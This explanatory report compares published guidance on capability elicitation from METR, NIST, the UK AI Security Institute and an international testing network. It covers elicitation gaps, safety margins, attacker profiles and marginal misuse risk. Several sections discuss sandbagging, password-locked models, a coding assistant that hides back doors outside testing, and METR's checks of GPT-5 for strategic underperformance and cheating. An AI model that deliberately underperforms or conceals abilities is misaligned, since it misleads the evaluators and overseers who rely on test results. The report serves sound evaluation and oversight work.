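# Published guidelines for capability elicitation from independent evaluators and government testing institutes

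## What capability elicitation is and who has published guidance on it

Capability elicitation means getting a trained AI model to show what it can do, so that a safety test does not understate its abilities. A model's score on a task depends a good deal on how the tester presents the task. Since 2024, a few bodies have published voluntary guidance on how to elicit capabilities adequately: METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous autonomous abilities; the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST); the UK's AI Security Institute; and an international network of government testing bodies.

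An evaluator might want to know whether a language model can find an input that crashes a small program. She pastes in the code and asks, and the model confidently gives an input that doesn't work. She then rewrites the prompt to tell the model to trace the code one function at a time and check its guesses, gives it a command line where it can run the program, and lets it try ten times instead of once. On the fourth try, the program crashes. The model itself had not changed, so if she had stopped after the first question, she would have wrongly recorded the ability as absent.

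Her first test left an *elicitation gap*, the difference between what a test showed and what the model could do with more or better elicitation. Her second test may have left one too, but she can't measure it because she doesn't know what a more patient or inventive tester would have gotten the model to do.

Most of the field's vocabulary can be explained with this example. An *agent* is a model that works in a loop with tools, so that it can take a series of actions towards a goal. The *scaffold* is the program around the model that supplies the prompts, the tools and some form of memory. A *token budget* limits how much text the model may read and write in one attempt (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the *transcript* is the full record of what it read, wrote and did. The evaluator could also have *fine-tuned* the model, which means training it further on selected data. Fine-tuning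 does change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

There is an easy way for her to fool herself here. If she keeps polishing the prompt until this one program crashes, she may end up with a prompt that works for this program and nothing else. Evaluators therefore divide their tasks into a *tuning set*, on which they may improve prompts, scaffold or model, and a *held-out set*, which they leave alone until the final score. (METR writes "dev set" and "test set" for these.)

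The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* includes techniques such as drafting several answers and keeping the best, and having several copies of a model criticise one another until they reach a better conclusion. The institute describes elicitation as "part science, part craft" and says that current methods transfer poorly between models and between tasks.

### Capability, safeguards, propensity and uplift

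The evaluator in the example ran a capability test, which measures what a model can do under helpful conditions. If the model had refused to help her break software, she would have learned something about its *safeguards* (refusal training, filters and other measures that stop a model from giving harmful help) but almost nothing about its ability. Testers who want to assess safeguards attack them as a malicious user would. For capability tests, METR tells evaluators not to treat an ethical refusal as an inability, since a small amount of fine-tuning would probably remove the refusal.

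*Propensity* is what a model tends to do. A model may be able to delete the log of its own mistakes but never do it, or do it one time in a thousand. To find out which, a tester has to watch what the model does without pushing it towards the act. *Human uplift* is how much a model helps a person. To measure it, researchers need human participants and a comparison with what those people could manage without the model, for instance with an internet search. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), treats safeguard, propensity and uplift tests as separate kinds of evaluation and excludes all three from its guidance.

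In practice, testers mix the categories. In October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with possible harmful as well as useful applications, which it developed in partnership with the US government's AI testing center. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested roughly 30 models. They generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%, which is a capability result. They also answered most of the questions they had recognised as potentially dual-use, which is a safeguards result. Scale's research lead described the aim partly in terms of uplift to a novice, but question scores can't establish uplift without the comparison the Network's definition calls for.

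### Why an understated score matters

If a model crashes a program during a test, the evaluator learns that it can do so, barring luck or cheating. A failure tells her much less, because the fault may lie with the prompt, the tools or the number of tries. Safety decisions often depend on this weaker evidence, as when a developer releases a model, or releases it with light safeguards, because testers looked for a dangerous ability and did not find it.

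METR gives several reasons for not simply testing the model as it stands. Outsiders could modify the model if its weights are published or stolen, and the developer's own employees could modify it too. Even if the weights are never published or stolen, users of a widely deployed model will try many approaches, and it is hard to put an upper limit on what clever prompting and tooling will uncover. A developer could also tweak a model to fail the test's particular tasks while keeping most of the relevant ability, and active elicitation by the evaluator makes this harder.

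In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated that enhancements after training can improve a model by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, where training compute is the amount of computation used to produce a model. People usually cite this figure for the size of the effect, and the AI Security Institute repeats it in its case for elicitation. An evaluator who skips the enhancements may therefore mistake a model for one with a fifth, or a twentieth, of its training compute. The estimate is now dated, since it rests on the models and techniques of its time. It is also in units of compute, so evaluators can't use it to work out how many points to add to a given score. They need some other basis for setting a *safety margin*, an allowance for capability that later elicitation may reveal.

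Evaluators can also overestimate a model's capabilities. METR concedes in *Resources*, the page that collects its evaluation materials, that its method may produce overestimates if evaluators excuse failures caused by the model's real limits. The Network is similarly concerned about overfitting, where testers tune the set-up so closely to the practice tasks that the result is misleading.

### The five documents

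METR published its *Guidelines for capability elicitation* in March 2024, together with a suite of tasks and an example protocol for testing autonomy. In January 2025, NIST published a draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1). It covers testing as one part of how developers should manage the risk that people will misuse large general-purpose models. The UK protocol is a short post with a checklist, which researchers at the UK institute wrote to make experiments consistent across their teams.

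In January 2026, NIST published another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2), which covers tests that software can run and score. The Network's text followed in July 2026. It builds explicitly on AI 800-2 and is meant to give outside evaluators more specific help, including with elicitation.

| Document | Issuing body | Date and version | Intended user | Scope | Legal force |
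|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR guidelines | METR | March 2024, v0.1 | AI developers and evaluators | Any capability in principle; METR had general autonomy in mind | Voluntary |
| NIST misuse draft (AI 800-1) | US AI Safety Institute at NIST | January 2025, second public draft | Mainly model developers, with material for others in the supply chain | Misuse risks to public safety and national security, across the AI lifecycle | Voluntary |
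| AI Security Institute protocol (UK) | AI Security Institute | 2025, post and checklist | The institute's own researchers; it encourages others to take part | Elicitation experiments in all its major risk areas, such as cyber and autonomous systems | Voluntary |
| NIST benchmark draft (AI 800-2) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST | January 2026, initial public draft | Technical staff at developers, deployers and third-party evaluators | Automated benchmark tests of language models and agent systems | Voluntary |
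| Network document | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | July 2026, first best-practice document | Third-party evaluators, especially new ones | Automated tests that already exist, mostly of capability; agent evaluations out of scope | Voluntary |

METR acknowledged that its guidelines had little evidence behind them. Its staff based them on their own experience of which failures were easy to fix. They had not yet run a full evaluation using the method, or tested by experiment whether the types of failure they describe are natural groups or behave as expected. METR asked readers to treat the recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". Its instructions for handling failed runs are unusually detailed, which could make them seem better supported than they are.

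The Network's members wrote their document for third-party evaluators who are starting out and will mostly run other people's tests, and they left agent evaluations out of its scope. They say many of their practices also apply to agents, but for scaffold design, agent reliability and setting up sandboxes (the isolated environments in which testers let an agent run code), they refer the reader to other texts, including AI 800-2 and METR's example protocol. This leaves out a lot, since the command line and the loop of guessing and checking in the example of the crashing program both belong to agent evaluation.

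### Where each document stands in December 2026

The two US drafts come from the same office, which has changed its name. The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, the new mission stressed American competitiveness and foreign threats. The center was still responsible for helping industry develop voluntary standards and for evaluating capabilities that might endanger national security.

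In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. By October the office was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), probably because of the order.

The misuse draft, AI 800-1, came earlier. The old institute presented it on 15 January 2025, in NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, as a revision that incorporated comments from more than 70 experts. Among other changes, the revision added appendices on measuring misuse risk, on chemical and biological misuse, and on cybersecurity. The comment period closed on 15 March 2025. In December 2025, Digital Policy Alert's regulatory tracker entry, *National Institute of Standards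 and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, still listed NIST as processing the comments. No final version appears to have come out since, so the draft looks dormant.

AI 800-2 is newer, and its future is harder to predict. Comments closed on 31 March 2026, the Network was still citing the initial public draft in July, and there is no sign of a final text. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press story carried by La Nación in November 2026, describes the center behind the draft as having a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The center had also stopped publishing its research, and Congress had been asking since August why it no longer released reports on the safety of particular AI systems.

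On 24 November 2026, a little over two weeks after the AP story, it nevertheless asked for comments on a new draft, this time about measuring uplift. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) gives the draft the number SP 2400-801 and sets a comment deadline of 22 February. CAISI had said in January that it expected to write guidelines for further types of evaluation, and this looks like one of them. It is unclear whether the new numbering means that NIST will reissue or replace the two AI 800 drafts.

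METR called its collection a "beta" and an early working draft, and said it hoped to improve it through numbered versions. Its page still listed the collection as v0.1 in November 2025. The Network members' July 2026 text cites METR's example protocol and a 2025 METR page on running agent evaluations, but not the elicitation guidelines. The guidelines are probably also dormant, at least in their 2024 form.

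The UK protocol has fared better. The institute has changed its name from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute, but the Network still refers evaluators to its work for the details of elicitation. The institute describes the more intuitive parts of its checklist as evolving norms, with a working group to maintain them, so there may never be a final version.

The Network has also dropped "safety" from its name. Ten members (Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US) founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and they now describe its work as strengthening the science behind AI evaluation. The members finished the document around a meeting in Seoul, and the UK's AI Security Institute announced it on 23 July 2026 in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*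 (2026). It is the most recent of the five documents. The Network presents it as complete and says that later publications may give separate guidance on the kinds of test it leaves out, including agent evaluations.

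## What a measured capability is supposed to represent

The evaluator with the crashing program could honestly report both a failure when she simply asked and a success after more work. A company that plans to paste code into a chat window needs to know about the failure, while a security agency worried about a patient criminal needs to know about the success and would also like an estimate of what the model could do with further work.

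### Typical use, moderate effort and upper bounds

The least demanding target is the model as its developer ships it, with the settings ordinary users have. The Network recommends test conditions close to real use when an evaluator wants to know how useful a model would be in a customer-facing application. Elicitation still matters, because a badly formatted prompt can make a model look worse than it would be in practice.

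OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some figures for performance in real use. It estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses similar data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's benchmark results badly mislead people about current abilities. Part of the gap between benchmark results and real use arises because METR chose to test agents on self-contained tasks that software can score. But Naam's objection also has some merit for risk assessment, because a criminal using a capable model would have to deal with messy real-world conditions too.

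Under METR's guidelines, a measured capability should represent what people could plausibly reach with moderate further effort, rather than what they get in typical use. The evaluator doesn't have to make all of that effort herself. She does some basic elicitation, looks at the remaining failures and corrects for those that more work would easily fix, so her final score is partly a forecast. She can stop when she knows of no approach that would predictably bring a large improvement. She doesn't have to rule out lucky finds, such as a team trying 100 strategies and finding one that works within a week. A tester can't promise much more than that, but the users of a widely deployed model can also try 100 strategies, so they may get more from the model than her score indicates, even if she followed the guidelines perfectly.

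A more demanding target is an upper bound. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on particular models' scores on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The definition has to include the deployment because nobody can test a model against every prompt and tool that someone may invent later.

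The Network lets evaluators choose the target. It says elicitation should bring out capabilities at a level relevant to the "measurement construct", its term for whatever the evaluator wants to measure. That level need not be the upper bound. An evaluator who wants to know whether a prompt works better on one model than another uses the same prompt for both. An evaluator who wants to know the best each model can do gives each one a prompt that suits it, and scores the answers by the same criteria. This flexibility suits evaluators who do commercial as well as safety work, but it also allows someone to test a dangerous ability at a low target and still follow the guidance. The main protection against this is that evaluators must define their purpose in advance and include it in their reports.

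The target also affects how to combine repeated attempts. If a model succeeds at a task one time in ten, someone who needs at least one success in 20 attempts has an 88% chance of getting it (1 − 0.9²⁰), while someone who needs six such tasks to succeed in a row has a one-in-a-million chance. METR's example protocol averages over attempts because its tasks are mostly routine steps that an autonomous system would have to chain together. For a task like building a bioweapon, where one success is enough, METR suggests giving the agent perhaps ten times the budget and letting it divide this between attempts. The Network suggests using mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk, but worst-case statistics would exaggerate the danger from long chains of routine tasks.

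### Human attackers and models that hold back

METR gives three reasons for not testing a model exactly as it is. People might modify it, it has many users, and its developer might train it to fail the test. The third reason is the weakest argument for elicitation. In the questions and answers attached to its example protocol, METR concedes that elicitation would not undo training aimed at the test tasks themselves, because evaluators try to improve the model across a range of tasks and avoid fitting it to the test.

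Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. *Human-bounding elicitation* sets an upper bound on what a person could get from the model by prompting it, fine-tuning it or giving it tools. *Generalization-bounding elicitation* sets an upper bound on what the model might do when something in its deployment inputs triggers behaviour that it did not show in the test. For instance, a coding assistant might write clean code for its testers but insert back doors when the inputs look like real company work.

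In both kinds, the developer replaces the person or model it worries about with a stand-in that is at least as dangerous. For a human attacker, the stand-in is a red team, a group that plays the attacker's part. The developer judges whether the team is good enough by comparing its labour and skills with the attacker's. In Redwood's example, a team of 100 full-time contractors outnumbers the likely pool of lone terrorists, and each contractor is probably more skilled than the terrorists.

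A model that holds back is harder to test, because its testers can't get a more capable version of it for comparison. They have to argue that it isn't holding back, or that their training has removed the tendency. METR's guidelines are mostly about human attackers, but they include one check for concealment. The evaluator runs the whole procedure on a password-locked model, which has been trained to act less capable unless the prompt contains a password. If the lock makes no difference to the final score, the procedure can overcome at least this artificial kind of concealment. In 2024, METR did not think this check needed to be a firm requirement.

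### From "we tried and it failed" to "it cannot"

An evaluator who wants to say that a model lacks a dangerous ability usually has only failed attempts as evidence. Her conclusion depends on several further claims:

1. The test tasks are a fair stand-in for the dangerous ability.
2. The model's own limits caused the failures.
3. There were enough attempts to rule out bad luck.
4. The people she is worried about could not do much better, now or later.
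5. The model was doing its best.

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences between its software tasks and real work: the tasks can be scored automatically, involve no other agents, rarely require careful use of limited resources and seldom punish mistakes. Witkin uses this to argue against reading too much into high scores. The same differences mostly make failures more convincing as evidence that a model lacks a capability, since a model that fails a simplified version of a job will probably struggle with the real one. A narrow choice of tasks is more worrying. METR acknowledges that a model could be extraordinarily persuasive but poor at using computers, and so be very dangerous without reaching any threshold in its tests.

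A model can also fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. The agent's code might cut off part of the instructions, or the model might refuse on ethical grounds. METR therefore asks someone to read every run that fell short of full marks, and it has a detailed system for deciding which failures to correct.

Bad luck can lower a model's score more than evaluators expect. METR found that success can vary a lot between runs of the same agent on the same task. If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. An evaluator whose safety argument depends on a score below some threshold should repeat the tests until the whole confidence interval lies below it, with a correction for stopping early. Otherwise, METR says to treat the model as above the threshold.

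It is harder to know what other people might achieve. If a developer's team spends a month on elicitation without large gains, METR counts this as "moderately good evidence" that nobody else will make huge gains without a large effort. The team may have overlooked some simple trick, though, and general progress in building agents may later make a difficult improvement easy. The team can look for an overlooked trick by testing more now, but it can't learn much that way about next year's methods.

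One claim behind a capability measurement is that the model was doing its best. Redwood Research considers models that may not do their best because they deliberately underperform (*sandbagging*), have a leftover aversion to harmful tasks, or habitually answer as a human would. Developers can try to train these behaviours away, but this works only if the model holds back on the training tasks as well as the test tasks, the training penalises it for doing so, and the penalty removes the behaviour.

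Any of these steps can fail. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and puts five in each set. If the model holds back only on colluding with another AI system, and that task is in the test set, the training won't address the problem. People may also be unable to demonstrate or recognise the model's best work. Redwood notes that AI agents on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, checked their scores about eight times as often as human participants did, so training them to imitate humans could make them worse. And if each demonstration takes an expert's time, the developer may not be able to collect enough of them.

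Redwood's author did not think the models of the time were capable of such targeted sandbagging. Later, when METR evaluated GPT-5, it checked for deliberate underperformance by having AI review the model's reasoning and by getting OpenAI to answer a checklist of assurances. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped establish that strategic underperformance was unlikely and also caught many cases of cheating. The conclusion depends partly on the accuracy of OpenAI's answers, and METR expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

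### Open, stolen and hosted models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune the model and build new scaffolds for it, and the developer can't withdraw the weights. A good red team may match any likely attacker on the day of release. But attackers will be able to use methods developed after release, and Redwood Research doubts that a developer could find a stand-in for the entire machine learning research community. If the red team fails to elicit a capability, that result can support the claim that attackers can't yet elicit it either. To justify publishing the weights, the developer also needs to forecast how much later methods will add.

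If the weights are private but could be stolen, the tests have to allow for fine-tuning by the thieves. For this reason, METR treats possessing the weights as a decision that needs its own threshold. Before a theft, the developer can retest the model as methods improve and tighten security if the tests show it is more dangerous than earlier ones did. After a theft, it can still test its own copy to learn what the thieves could do, but it can no longer withdraw the model. The testing effort needed also depends on who could plausibly steal the weights, and NIST's misuse draft uses the attacker's resources as a measure.

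Users who can reach a model only through an interface can't change its weights unless the developer offers fine-tuning, but they can try any number of prompts and tools. Even so, this is the easiest case in which to treat a model's failure on a test as evidence that it lacks a capability, because the developer can repeat the test and restrict the model if the results change. Redwood Research's proposal for periodic retesting assumes that the software stays secure on the developer's servers. Secure servers don't protect against a model that deliberately underperforms on tests, though, especially if the developer's own staff use it to write code.

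### The safety margin

METR's example protocol adds a safety margin for future improvements. The developer measures the model's score on the task suite, adjusts it for later scaling and elicitation, and compares the adjusted score with a threshold for the action it wants to take, such as deploying the model, publishing its weights or training a more powerful successor. The adjustment has to cover other people's fine-tuning if the developer publishes the weights, and the extra training compute if it trains a successor.

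METR expresses the score as a *horizon* in hours of human working time, roughly the task length at which an agent's failures on shorter tasks balance its successes on longer ones. One of METR's illustrative agents scores 1.7 hours. Suppose a developer had set 8 hours as the limit for publishing weights. It could publish if it expected later elicitation to multiply the horizon by four, to 6.8 hours, but not if it expected a factor of five, which would give 8.5 hours. METR doesn't supply a multiplier, but it refers to its own rough estimates of elicitation gaps and suggests that similar experiments could show how the score grows with compute and effort.

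In 2024, METR did not feel able to defend a full set of thresholds. It made a single "very conservative" proposal that if the measured horizon was below 1 hour, none of these actions seemed likely to carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even with a further fourfold increase in effective compute. A horizon above 1 hour did not necessarily mean that a model was dangerous, and METR thought the right response to a worrying score would often be to pause and build better tests before taking expensive precautions.

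Frontier models have since gone well past 1 hour, although METR now measures something slightly different. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long humans typically take on tasks that a model completes half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates: 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The Opus 4.6 estimate is very uncertain because the model could do most of the test, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the bottom of that range is more than five times METR's 2024 limit, so the difference between the two measures hardly matters here.

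The safety factor a model's score needs depends on where the score falls on the scale. METR wanted an evenly spaced scale in 2024 but had not checked whether it had one. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's later horizons with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were only slightly harder for AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes, while above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If difficulty also rose little below 30 minutes on METR's 2024 scale, a model that scored 5 minutes needed a much larger safety factor than one that scored 2 hours, because a little more elicitation could have raised the 5-minute score to 30 minutes.

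METR has since added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks are longer and more open-ended, and some depend on judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. It is hard to tell how much of this failure better elicitation would fix, because improving a prompt or scaffold takes many rounds of trial and scoring, and here a person has to judge every attempt.

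## NIST's draft guidance on misuse risk and the resources of an attacker

METR wants a score to represent what people could reach with moderate further effort, while NIST bases the level of effort on the likely attackers. The January 2025 draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* recommends that a developer describe those attackers before it trains a model, later test the model with them in mind, and then allow for anything the attackers could do that the developer's own testers couldn't. This only works if the developer knows a good deal about the attackers' time, money and skill.

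### Threat profiles and marginal risk

NIST calls its description of an attacker a *threat profile*. It covers who the attacker is, what harmful task they want to do, how the model would help them and how that would lead to harm. One ability may need several profiles, since a criminal gang and a government would use automatic discovery of software flaws differently. For chemical and biological weapons, NIST separates states from other actors and suggests three profiles for the others: an organised violent group with some money and perhaps access to a laboratory, an individual with PhD-level expertise, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise and few resources.

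Developers can then rate each attacker's laboratory experience, available time, access to materials and ability to use AI models. NIST's category for the ability to use models includes "elicitation capabilities", such as building tools for a model and fine-tuning it on private data. How much elicitation is enough therefore depends on which attacker profile the developer is worried about.

The draft applies to *marginal risk*, the additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces. If a would-be poisoner already owns a textbook on growing a dangerous bacterium, a chatbot that gives the same instructions adds almost no marginal risk, however good its answer is. Developers should compare what an attacker could do with the new model to what the same attacker could do with other tools, including existing AI models. The model adds little for a professional laboratory that can already make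 a known pathogen, but it might help a novice more.

NIST gives a simple calculation for cyber attacks. If a model automates a task that takes up 20% of an attacker's working time, the attacker can do the same work in 80% of the time and so attempt 25% more attacks. The marginal risk is then a quarter of the existing harm from that kind of attack. NIST warns that the real relationship probably isn't this exact, because the extra targets may be harder to break into, or because attacks that take less time may attract more attackers. The calculation also assumes that the average attacker can get the model to do the task reliably, which has to be tested by elicitation.

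Poor elicitation can distort either side of the comparison. If evaluators spend a month on the new model but use an old model's score from a quick test on its launch day, they will exaggerate the marginal risk. If they rush the new model's test after the public has had a year to learn how to use the old one, they will understate the marginal risk. NIST suggests that cyber evaluators equalise the computing cost of running the models they compare, but does not suggest the same for staff effort.

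Counting existing models as part of the baseline can also hide a cumulative increase in risk. If ten developers in turn each release a model slightly more dangerous than the last, each can truthfully report a small marginal risk, even though the tenth model may be far more dangerous than anything people had before the first.

### What evaluators should do

Objective 4 of the draft is about measuring misuse risk, and its Practice 4.1 covers capability tests. NIST recommends testing a model during training, after training and once it is part of a product. Developers can begin with cheap automated tests and move on to expensive ones if the results are unclear or worrying. Two of the practice's eight recommendations deal directly with elicitation:

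- Evaluators should "maximize model performance" on the test tasks by adjusting prompts, improving the scaffold, fine-tuning the model or other means.
- If a threat actor could put in more effort or resources than the evaluators did, they should account for the gap when they interpret the results.

NIST doesn't set a number of hours, a budget or a stopping rule for the first recommendation. Evaluators can always try one more prompt, so they can never show that they have maximised performance. The second recommendation makes the first workable, because evaluators can do as much as their resources allow and make an allowance for the rest. But NIST has no method for calculating that allowance from the shortfall in effort. It concedes in the cyber appendix that evaluators still need better ways to estimate how much users will improve a model after release. Elsewhere it suggests that developers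 consider a safety margin, with a larger one for more severe or less certain risks.

There is also some tension between maximising a model's performance and imitating an attacker. In the cyber appendix, NIST describes the purpose of elicitation as getting about as much out of the model as the threat actors in the scenario could. A government hacking unit could get close to the maximum, but a teenager with a chat subscription would get far less than the developer's own engineers. An evaluator who follows Practice 4.1 exactly would therefore overstate what the teenager can do today. The recommendation about gaps is clearly written for testers who get less out of the model than the attacker could, not for those who get more.

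#### Choosing the tasks

Appendix C sorts tests by their setting, from written questions through questions with tools to computer environments and physical experiments. It also sorts them by how closely the task resembles the real misuse. In the closest tests, testers might make an authorised attempt to break into a real computer system, or help someone synthesise a harmless agent that behaves like a dangerous one. Less close tests use single steps of the harmful task, tasks that draw on similar skills, or easier tasks.

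Testing a model on easier tasks or single steps is attractive because it takes less effort, and because a well-elicited model that fails them will probably fail the whole job too. But models increasingly pass these tests. NIST noted in January 2025 that the best models often matched human experts on the easier biology tasks, which made those tasks much less useful for ruling out danger.

Developers can also save money by comparing a new model with an older, better-understood one. In one of NIST's examples, laboratory studies have established how much an older model helps people make viruses, and the new model scores much lower on questions about laboratory troubleshooting. A developer might conclude that the new model's risk is manageable. That conclusion is only safe if the testers elicited the new model's capabilities at least as well as the old one's.

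#### Techniques for cyber and biology tests

The detailed advice on elicitation is in the appendices, which mostly describe what organisations "can" or "may" do. Cyber evaluators can keep a tuning set of similar tasks, try out agent designs and prompts on it, read the transcripts to fix causes of failure, and select the scaffold that works best. An endnote to this passage cites METR's elicitation guidelines. The agent should have the tools a human expert would use, such as a debugger and a decompiler, which turns compiled software back into readable code. Evaluators can also check transcripts for tools the agent tried to use and install them in advance.

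Evaluators can also improve a model's score by running it for longer. They can allow longer reasoning and more tool calls, or run many attempts and combine them. If a machine can check success, as with finding a software flaw, they can keep the best attempt. Otherwise, they can take a majority vote. NIST suggests recording or controlling the cost of these methods, partly so that it approximates what an attacker would be willing to pay.

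For biology, NIST cites joint tests by the US and UK institutes in which models did better on DNA and protein sequence tasks once they could run Python and specialist software. It also advises testers to minimise false negatives (wrongly concluding that a model lacks a dangerous ability) and to err on the side of caution when tests disagree.

Participants in an uplift study of malicious use should have roughly the attacker's expertise and time. If the organisers must fit weeks of work into a few hours, they should shrink the task. Participants should also get time to learn how to prompt the model. The analysis may need to focus on the best performers, because a few people who learn to use the model very well could be dangerous even if the average participant gains little.

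NIST advises evaluators to use evidence to estimate how much further elicitation would add to a model's capabilities after release. They may choose a larger estimate if the model is of a new kind that existing scaffolds don't suit. They can also watch how people adapt models already on the market.

#### Records of the test

Developers following Practice 4.1 would record their tasks and results for each threat profile, explain how the tasks relate to the misuse they are worried about, and describe their method, including prompts and model settings, in enough detail for someone else to reproduce the test. NIST doesn't list the elicitation team's size, skills or hours among these records, although it lists the equivalent facts for red teams that attack a model's safeguards. The omission is odd, because a reader needs those facts to judge how the testers compare with an attacker. The cyber appendix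 partly makes up for it by suggesting that evaluators document costs and report ablation experiments, in which they remove one technique at a time to see how much it contributed.

### The difficulty of imitating an attacker

NIST lists the difficulty of emulating threat actors among the main challenges in managing misuse risk. A developer may be unable to reproduce an attacker's resources, time, infrastructure or specialist knowledge. Some realistic tests, such as trying to make a volatile chemical, would be dangerous or unethical. In cybersecurity, evaluators working to a deadline also can't recreate the work of everyone who adapts a model after its release.

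NIST suggests making the job easier for red teams that test safeguards, to compensate for the resources they lack. The developer can give the team more access to the model than an attacker would have, or split a complex task into pieces. Evaluators could do something similar in a capability test. If an attacker would spend three months looking for a flaw in a large program, the evaluators could tell the model which file contains the flaw and give it two days. NIST mentions varying how much a model is told about a flaw in advance, but as a way to produce tasks of different difficulty levels. The substitution is rough because nobody knows how many weeks of searching a given hint replaces.

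The AI Security Institute describes attackers in terms that are easier to test: their technical ability to apply elicitation techniques, their domain expertise for writing good prompts and judging the answers, and their access to computing power for expensive methods such as several cooperating agents. An attacker may have one of these and lack another. A software engineer might be able to build a scaffold that a virologist could not, but then believe a protocol that the virologist would immediately know was wrong. A rich group could buy computing power and hire both.

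Each difference corresponds to something evaluators can add or take away, whereas with NIST's labels, such as "organised violent non-state group", they have to guess what the group could do with a model. But the UK post doesn't set levels on any of the three scales, so two evaluators could still build very different versions of the same attacker. Penetration testers have a points system for rating an attacker's resources, and neither document has anything comparable.

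### One cyber model and two attackers

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model would help people break into a common type of web server through a flaw that nobody has fixed yet. It runs the test twice, once using the model as a novice would and once as a well-funded team would. Both runs measure capability, so the developer turns off refusals and filters and tests those safeguards separately. The numbers in this example are invented.

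| | Tested as a novice would use it | Tested as a well-funded team would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Copied from public guides | Written by security experts, who revise them after reading transcripts |
| Scaffold | The agent product as sold | Custom-built and chosen on a tuning set of older flaws |
| Tools | Whatever the product includes | Debugger, decompiler and a working copy of the server |
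| Attempts | One, against a real server whose owner is watching | Fifty on the copy, keeping one that works |
| Fine-tuning | None | Only if the team could get the weights or the developer offers fine-tuning |
| Success per attempt | 3% | 10% |
| Chance of breaking in | 3% | 99.5% |

The number of attempts matters because of a distinction that NIST draws in the cyber appendix. Some attackers can try again and again on their own copy of a target, while others have to get it right against a system whose defenders may notice a failure. The novice doesn't know how to build a copy, so he gets one try. The team needs one success in fifty, and its chance is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. With the novice's prompts and scaffold but fifty tries on a copy, the chance would already be 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or 78%. In this example, then, the copy and the budget account for most of the difference, and the expert scaffold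 for much less. (The sums assume that attempts are independent. A model that makes the same mistake every time would do worse.)

A developer that ran only the novice test would report that the model rarely succeeds, while one that ran only the team test would report that it almost always does. Both reports would be accurate for the attacker tested, but calculating the marginal risk also requires each attacker's success rate without the model. Suppose the team would break in 90% of the time without the model and the novice never would. The model then adds about 10 percentage points for the team and 3 for the novice. If 20 such teams and 10,000 such novices each made one attempt, the model would cause about 2 extra break-ins by teams and 300 by novices.

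The teams would probably choose more valuable targets, and the model might save them weeks of work, which a success rate doesn't measure. But developers can't conclude from the higher score alone that the well-funded attacker is the greater worry. They also need to estimate the number of attackers and the damage each could do, as NIST asks.

The novice result could also go out of date quickly. If someone publishes the team's scaffold and a script that sets up a copy of the server, the novice only has to pay for fifty attempts. His chance of success could then approach the team's without any change to the model. The team test is therefore partly a forecast of what novices will be able to do later. The AI Security Institute similarly suggests that elicitation experiments may be an inexpensive way to predict future capabilities. For the same reason, a developer that plans to publish the weights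 should rely mainly on the team test.

### What changed between the two drafts

In its first draft, published in July 2024, NIST asked developers to test systems that were "reasonably optimized for performance" on the task. The January 2025 draft sets a more demanding standard, to maximise performance, and names specific techniques, including fine-tuning. Both drafts required evaluators to allow for any gap between their own effort and an attacker's.

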